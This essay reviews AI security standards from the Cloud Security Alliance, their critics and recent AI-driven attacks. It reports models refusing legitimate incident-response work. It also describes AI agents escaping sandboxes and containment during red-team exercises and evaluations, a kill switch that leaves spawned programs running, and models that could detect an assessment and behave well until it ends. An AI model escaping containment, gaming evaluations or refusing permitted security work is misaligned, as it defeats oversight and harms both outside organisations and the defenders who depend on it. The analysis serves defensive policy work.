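If disclosures arrive at random times, a company that installs fixes every 30 days waits an average of 15 days after each one. When attackers needed five months to exploit a flaw, the company installed the fix first. If attackers need two days, the company is vulnerable for about 13 days on average, and if they need six hours, it is vulnerable for nearly 15. The drop from two days to six hours makes little difference to this company but matters much more to one that already patches within a day.

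The Clock can measure only flaws that someone exploits, so six hours isn't the expected time before an attack on any given flaw. Companies can still fix less dangerous flaws later. They also have reason to test a patch before installing it everywhere, because a faulty patch can bring down the systems it was meant to protect.

The April notes also say that 60 percent of older security vendors might not survive, but they give no deadline, so the prediction is hard to check. In June Sima predicted a "forest fire" among bloated security startups and expected the survivors to have advantages that AI can't easily copy, such as hardware or regulatory expertise. His venture studio has a stake in both predictions, since its companies could take customers from older vendors but are startups themselves.

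### Attackers with the same tools

Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start, but Ellis (2026) argues in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* that AI is widening the attackers' lead. An attacker can automatically turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks on tens of thousands of targets, while a defender may need a committee's approval to change one machine, and some machines can't be changed at all. His example is an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because other essential software depends on it, so finding flaws faster doesn't help protect it.

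Sima and Rajan now share much of this diagnosis. The notes to their 13 November 2026 episode warn against defending at "meeting speed" and call an autonomous AI defence the "only viable" answer to an AI-powered attack. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) covers a similarly urgent open letter signed by more than 100 people and organisations.

MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) objects that most attackers hadn't adopted generative AI as of September. Attacks that use it make headlines while ordinary phishing doesn't, which distorts even experts' impressions. PromptLock, which vendors and news sites called the first AI-powered ransomware, turned out to be a New York University research project that nobody had used in a real attack.

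Unit 42, the incident-response group at Palo Alto Networks, investigated a ransomware attack in which a person used AI agents to break into a company's network. The agents did in less than 10 hours what would normally take human teams about two weeks.

One case doesn't show that such attacks are common, so MalwareTech may still be right about adoption. The notes to the *AI Security Podcast* of 18 November, with guest Chris Jones of Axonius, also list familiar root causes of incidents: service accounts with too many permissions, access tokens that stay valid for too long, and companies not knowing what systems they have. That is close to Sima's position in 2023, and it makes "only viable" look like an exaggeration. But a persistent attacker needs only one gap, and good practice is still hard to achieve everywhere.

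By December 2026 Sima was chief security officer of Hadrian, which underwent an unannounced AI red team exercise, a simulated attack to test its defences. He told the *AI Security Podcast* that the agents began with a login route that Hadrian hadn't mapped. They exploited its AI gateway, the software that passes requests between a company's systems and AI models, and escaped from the isolated environment it ran in. They had administrator access to production systems in under two hours. In a second, stealthier round, they found a zero-day in a firewall.

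The unmapped login route was the kind of coverage gap Sima had described in 2024, and better ordinary security might have closed it. The firewall flaw was harder to defend against because no patch existed. Sima's answer is to limit what an intruder can reach, contain attacks automatically and set up decoys, such as fake accounts that no employee has a reason to use. These methods work even if defenders don't know which flaw the attacker used, and security teams have used versions of them for years.

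The gateway attack also complicates his 2024 advice on where to put a prompt firewall, because the point through which all text passes is now a target too. The December notes call the gateway a company's "new crown jewel".

Sima also wants defenders to run open-weight models, which anyone can download and operate, because the leading commercial models' safeguards can block legitimate security work. This happened after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test in 2026. According to SANS, the response team asked leading models to help reconstruct events from the attack data, and the models refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish responders from attackers. Attackers can use open models too, but a company that waits until an incident to find out whether its AI can be used for this work has little time to replace it.

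## 2024 to 2026: From working groups to auditable controls and a foundation

By March 2026 the AI Safety Initiative had produced more than 30 white papers, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026). Two papers from 2024 overlap with Sima's advice. One gave the working groups common terms for threats to LLMs, such as data poisoning and model theft. The other, on authorisation in systems built around LLMs, advised developers to decide and enforce permissions outside the model. Sima similarly argued that year that a search assistant should run with the permissions of whoever is asking. The governance group's *AI Resilience* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2024) had a broader subject and proposed a way to benchmark AI safety.

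A customer can't easily tell whether a supplier has followed a white paper, so the CSA created the AI Controls Matrix (AICM), a list of security controls that customers and auditors can use to assess an organisation.

### The AI Controls Matrix

The CSA released the first version of the AI Controls Matrix in July 2025 (Cloud Security Alliance, *AI Controls Matrix v1*, 2025). The current version has 247 control objectives, four more than the original, in 18 domains (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, 2026). It extends the Cloud Controls Matrix, the CSA's older list for cloud services, and takes 17 of its domains from that list. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* lists them all, and most, such as encryption, logging, human resources and data-centre security, would be familiar to any security team. The only new domain is Model Security, whose 13 controls cover topics such as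 poisoned models and the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Thirteen of 247 controls is about 5 percent, which happens to match Sima's estimate of how much AI security is specific to AI. The real share of AI-specific controls is higher, because some of the older domains have gained them too, such as the control against prompt injection in application security. The CSA also started from a cloud checklist, so the matrix was bound to include many cloud controls. It is therefore better evidence of how the CSA sees the problem than of how much of the problem is specific to AI.

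The CSA classifies each control by whether it is specific to AI, who is responsible for it, which part of the system it protects, when in the system's life it applies, and which threats it addresses. Responsibility can fall on five kinds of organisation. Suppose a bank buys a customer-service chatbot from a startup, which built it on another company's model and runs it on a rented cloud. The company that trained the model is the model provider, the cloud company is the cloud service provider, the startup is the application provider and the bank is the AI customer. An orchestrated service provider, if there is one, runs the layer that connects models to applications.

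Some controls belong to one of these organisations and others are shared. The bank can't inspect how the model was trained, but it can decide which customer records the chatbot may read. Dividing up the controls is useful, but suppliers who help write the list have the most to gain from this part of it, since they don't have to pay for controls assigned to the customer.

The CSA has also compared the AICM with other standards. Bregkou gives the number of AICM controls that each one covers:

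| Standard | Fully covered | Partly covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4 (German criteria for AI cloud services) | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (international standard for managing AI) | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1 (certification for AI agents) | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST AI RMF and AI 600-1 (US risk frameworks) | 18 | 119 | 110 |

A company that already meets the German criteria would have little left to do for the AICM. The comparison with the EU AI Act counts AICM controls that are missing from the Act but not duties in the Act that are missing from the AICM, so a company could implement all 247 controls and still not know how far it was from complying with the law.

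AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, doesn't cover 104 of the AICM's controls. Of these, 97 concern matters such as physical security, staff and business continuity, which AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to general security standards. Those 97 controls make up nearly 40 percent of the AICM.

### From a control to a certificate

The AICM's control against prompt injection is AIS-15. A company that wants to show it meets this control begins with the AI-CAIQ, a set of 320 questions based on the matrix. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) says the company has to document how it implements each control, what evidence it has, and where its responsibility ends and the customer's begins. The CSA suggests gathering policies, procedures, risk assessments and model documentation.

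For something like Podjarny's email assistant, an assessor should want more than that. Useful evidence would include a diagram of every place where outside text reaches the model, a list of what the assistant can do without approval, and a record of the attacks testers tried, including those they adapted to get past the company's filter. Logs could show whether a person approved each outgoing message. A policy against prompt injection would be worth very little by itself, because it wouldn't stop an attacker.

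The CSA lets companies answer "yes" to a control that has minor gaps if they document the gaps with a plan and a target date for fixing them. This works for most controls. For example, a company can quickly fix a server that isn't sending its logs to the right place. It works badly for prompt injection, which nobody knows how to fix completely. An honest company would have to report a gap with no credible date for closing it, while a less careful one could install a prompt firewall and answer "yes".

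Companies can list these answers publicly through STAR for AI, the CSA's assurance programme. The CSA launched it on 23 October 2025 as an extension of STAR, its existing programme for cloud services (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). At Level 1, a company publishes its own completed questionnaire without an outside audit. It can add a badge by having the answers checked by Valid-AI-ted, the CSA's automated scoring tool. Level 2 requires third-party assurance. It opened on 20 November 2025, and Microsoft and Zendesk were the first to qualify, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025).

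The first version of Level 2 was weaker than "third-party" might suggest. An accredited body certified the company's AI management system under ISO 42001. The company then filled in the AI-CAIQ itself, and Valid-AI-ted scored it. The outside auditor apparently didn't have to check each AICM control. The CSA called this an initial version and planned to strengthen it.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* now lists four routes, based on ISO 27001 (the general standard for managing information security), ISO 42001, both standards, or SOC 2 (an auditor's report on a supplier's controls). All four still require a questionnaire that has passed Valid-AI-ted. According to the Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, the ISO 42001 route now includes an assessment of the additional AI controls, which is an improvement if auditors test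 the controls rather than read about them.

The CSA often mentions that its registry has more than 3,400 assessments, but that figure counts assessments of cloud providers, not AI listings. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) named only four organisations that had submitted to STAR for AI by May: Anthropic, Microsoft, Sierra and Zendesk. The article criticised the absence of companies that sell security for AI agents, since their customers would want to judge them by the standards they claim to enforce. At least one company of roughly this kind has since joined. Responsible AI Solutions, a Singapore startup that sells software for governing AI while it runs, has had a self-assessment in the registry since August, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Responsible AI Solutions Pte. Ltd* (2026).

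### The CSAI Foundation

On 23 March 2026 the CSA launched the CSAI Foundation, a separate non-profit that it called "the next evolution" of the AI Safety Initiative. The foundation's mission for the year was "Securing the Agentic Control Plane". Sima uses "control plane" for the channel that carries instructions to a model, but the foundation uses it for the systems that verify AI agents' identities, control what they may do and how they work together, and monitor them. These systems should limit the damage if an attacker gets an instruction into the channel Sima describes.

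It started with six programmes:

- *AI Risk Observatory* monitors agents in real use and tracks their vulnerabilities.
- *Agentic Best Practices* writes guidance on agents' identities, permissions and payments.
- *Education, Credentialing & Awareness* trains and certifies people, including high school students.
- *CxOtrust for Agentic AI* brings together the executives who have to approve and secure agents.
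- *Global Assurance & Trust* expands STAR for AI.
- *Future Forward Initiatives* takes on more experimental projects, such as certifying agents themselves.

The results so far are more modest than the plans. At launch, the foundation said it would run an authority to assign CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for software vulnerabilities, to flaws in AI agents. The CSA received authorisation in April, but at first only for flaws in its own software tools, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026). That month the foundation also took over two specifications for controlling agents, one donated by Vanta, a corporate member of the CSA. The founders of both specifications still lead the work.

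A seventh programme, the AI Resilience Center of Excellence, followed in August. It works on containing AI agents and recovering from the damage they do, and its lead benefactor is the data-security company Rubrik. CSAI Foundation's *Advancing the frontier of AI security & safety* lists Rubrik among the organisations "underwriting the mission", along with the security companies Qualys and Zscaler and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

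### The "AI Vulnerability Storm"

In April 2026, the CSA and SANS published *The “AI Vulnerability Storm”*, a paper on Mythos for CISOs who needed a plan by Monday morning. Evron, Mogull and Lee (2026) argue that AI finds flaws and turns them into attacks faster than security teams can respond, and that the problem isn't limited to one model. They set out what a company should begin within a week, within 45 days and within a year.

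Much of the advice is familiar. SecurityWeek quotes the authors telling companies to "focus on the basics", including multifactor authentication, segmentation and egress filtering. Segmentation divides a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest. Egress filtering restricts what can leave the network, which also removes one part of Willison's lethal trifecta. Sima made the same argument in 2023 about much slower attacks.

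The less familiar part is "VulnOps", a permanent operation for handling vulnerabilities as they arrive rather than in monthly batches. The CSA has since expanded on it in a separate paper covering how many fixes an organisation can install, how to check them before they go out, and how to keep working when it falls behind. These are the right questions, because a company that receives 500 fixes a week and can safely install only 200 will fall further behind however quickly it learns about the other 300.

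The CSA doesn't name Sima among the paper's authors or contributors, though it thanks 250 CISOs who edited the text. Sounil Yu, one of the named contributors, said on Sima's podcast a month later that prompt injection was a red herring.

### Catastrophic risk

The foundation's Catastrophic Risk Annex goes furthest beyond Sima's 2023 focus on safe deployment. It will extend the AICM to cover uncontrolled AI systems, the loss of human oversight and other large-scale, irreversible harms. The CSA mentioned the Annex at the foundation's launch in March, announced it in detail in April with support from Coefficient Giving, and presented it again in August as work began.

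Experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and national security are to write and stress-test the controls. Auditors will then try them on real systems. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026) gave a schedule: controls by September 2026, methods for testing them by December, pilot assessments in the first half of 2027, and registry entries and a public report by the end of that year. Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* (2026) pointed out that the April announcement did not include the text of any control. In August the expert group was still working on the controls.

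The CSA has at least described what it wants to test, including whether an agent can get around a requirement for human approval and whether a kill switch still works under pressure. An assessor could start an agent on a long task, let it launch other programs, and then order it to stop. If the agent stops but a program it launched keeps running, the switch has failed, even if the company reported in its questionnaire that it works.

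Tests like this are clearly better than asking for policies, but they are less convincing for the most dangerous systems. Unlike an ordinary program, a sufficiently capable model might detect that it is being assessed and could behave well until the assessment is over. The controls that work best against this don't depend on the model's behavior, such as a switch that cuts its access to computing power and the network.

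The CSA's chief analyst, Rich Mogull, gave advice of this kind after the summer's containment failures. In *Downwind of the Labs*, Mogull (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed escapes of their own after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Meta's model reached another company's systems because a testing firm made a configuration error.

Mogull compares these escapes to industrial accidents. When a cloud service fails, the victims are mostly customers who chose it and signed a contract. Even the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, which brought down about 8.5 million computers, directly affected only organisations that had installed the product. Hugging Face had not agreed to any of this and was "simply downwind". Mogull thinks these are the first significant cases in which such an accident directly hit an organisation with no relationship to the company that caused it.

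He expects the same problem to spread to any company whose agents have passwords, tools and network access. He advises those companies to isolate agents as if they were adversaries, monitor them without relying on the agents' own logs, and plan for harm to outsiders.

The 2023 initiative was mostly concerned with protecting an organisation that uses AI. Mogull also wants to protect everyone else from that organisation, and he treats the agent as a possible attacker. The CSA had announced the Annex months before the escapes, so they can't explain why it took up catastrophic risk. But they make it hard to keep treating deployment and loss of control as separate problems. The methods have changed less than the subject, since isolation, independent logs and an off switch are all ordinary security measures. Better configuration might have prevented Meta's escape.

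### What Sima does as chair

The Cloud Security Alliance's profile of Sima still listed him as chair in autumn 2026. He sat on the initiative's executive council, which was meant to set the overall direction, with people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and CISA. It is harder to connect him to particular documents. Bregkou credits the AICM to the Security Controls Catalog Working Group and the wider CSA research community. The CSA's *Catastrophic Risk Annex* names two CSA executives, Daniele Catteddu and John Yeoh, as its leaders. The announcement of the foundation quotes Reavis and Easterly but not Sima.

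The part-time role he described in 2023 would fit this pattern. He may well have influenced the work in meetings, but readers should distinguish the CSA's controls from his own opinions, including those on the podcast.

### Industry authors and checklists

Companies that sell security products have contributed to much of this work. Precize, an AI security company, says in *Cloud Security Alliance’s brand-new AI Controls Matrix (AICM v1.0)* that it was a named contributor to the AICM. Evron and Yu both work for Knostic, which sells AI security. The CSA wrote its VulnOps paper with Qualys, which sells vulnerability management software and helps fund the foundation. These commercial interests don't make the advice wrong, but they make a company like Qualys unlikely to recommend less vulnerability management.

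The CSA responds that its standards favour no vendor and come from a broad consensus. It puts drafts out for open review, and the Mythos paper was written by people acting as individuals rather than for their employers. It also describes the Annex as independent, non-commercial research, paid for by a philanthropic funder. These safeguards work well against favouritism towards one product but do less about interests the whole industry shares, such as avoiding stricter government rules. Mogull warns that if the industry doesn't regulate itself, governments will do it with "a sledgehammer instead of a screwdriver". He may be right, but a regulated industry would be expected to say the same.

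A completed checklist also may not show that a system is secure, and the CSA partly agrees. In its April plan for the Annex, it wrote that many existing controls are too abstract to validate or too static to capture what a system does while running. The CSA was arguing for new controls on catastrophic risk, but the same criticism applies to prompt injection.

The AICM won a CSO Award in 2026, and Resilient Cyber called it robust and coherent. Neither is evidence that companies using it have fewer incidents, and the CSA's guides to STAR for AI don't compare incidents at listed and unlisted companies. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because the first companies to seek a listing tend to be large ones that already have compliance teams. IBM's breach data suggest that access controls help, which supports including them in the AICM, but the data don't show that certification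 gets companies to use those controls properly.

A registry listing may not cover the risks a company creates when it tests its models. Anthropic had submitted to the registry by May, and it was one of the companies that disclosed an escape during testing that summer. The questionnaire concerns an AI service that a company offers to customers, but the escape happened in an evaluation, so a customer could have read every answer without learning about the risk to an outsider like Hugging Face.
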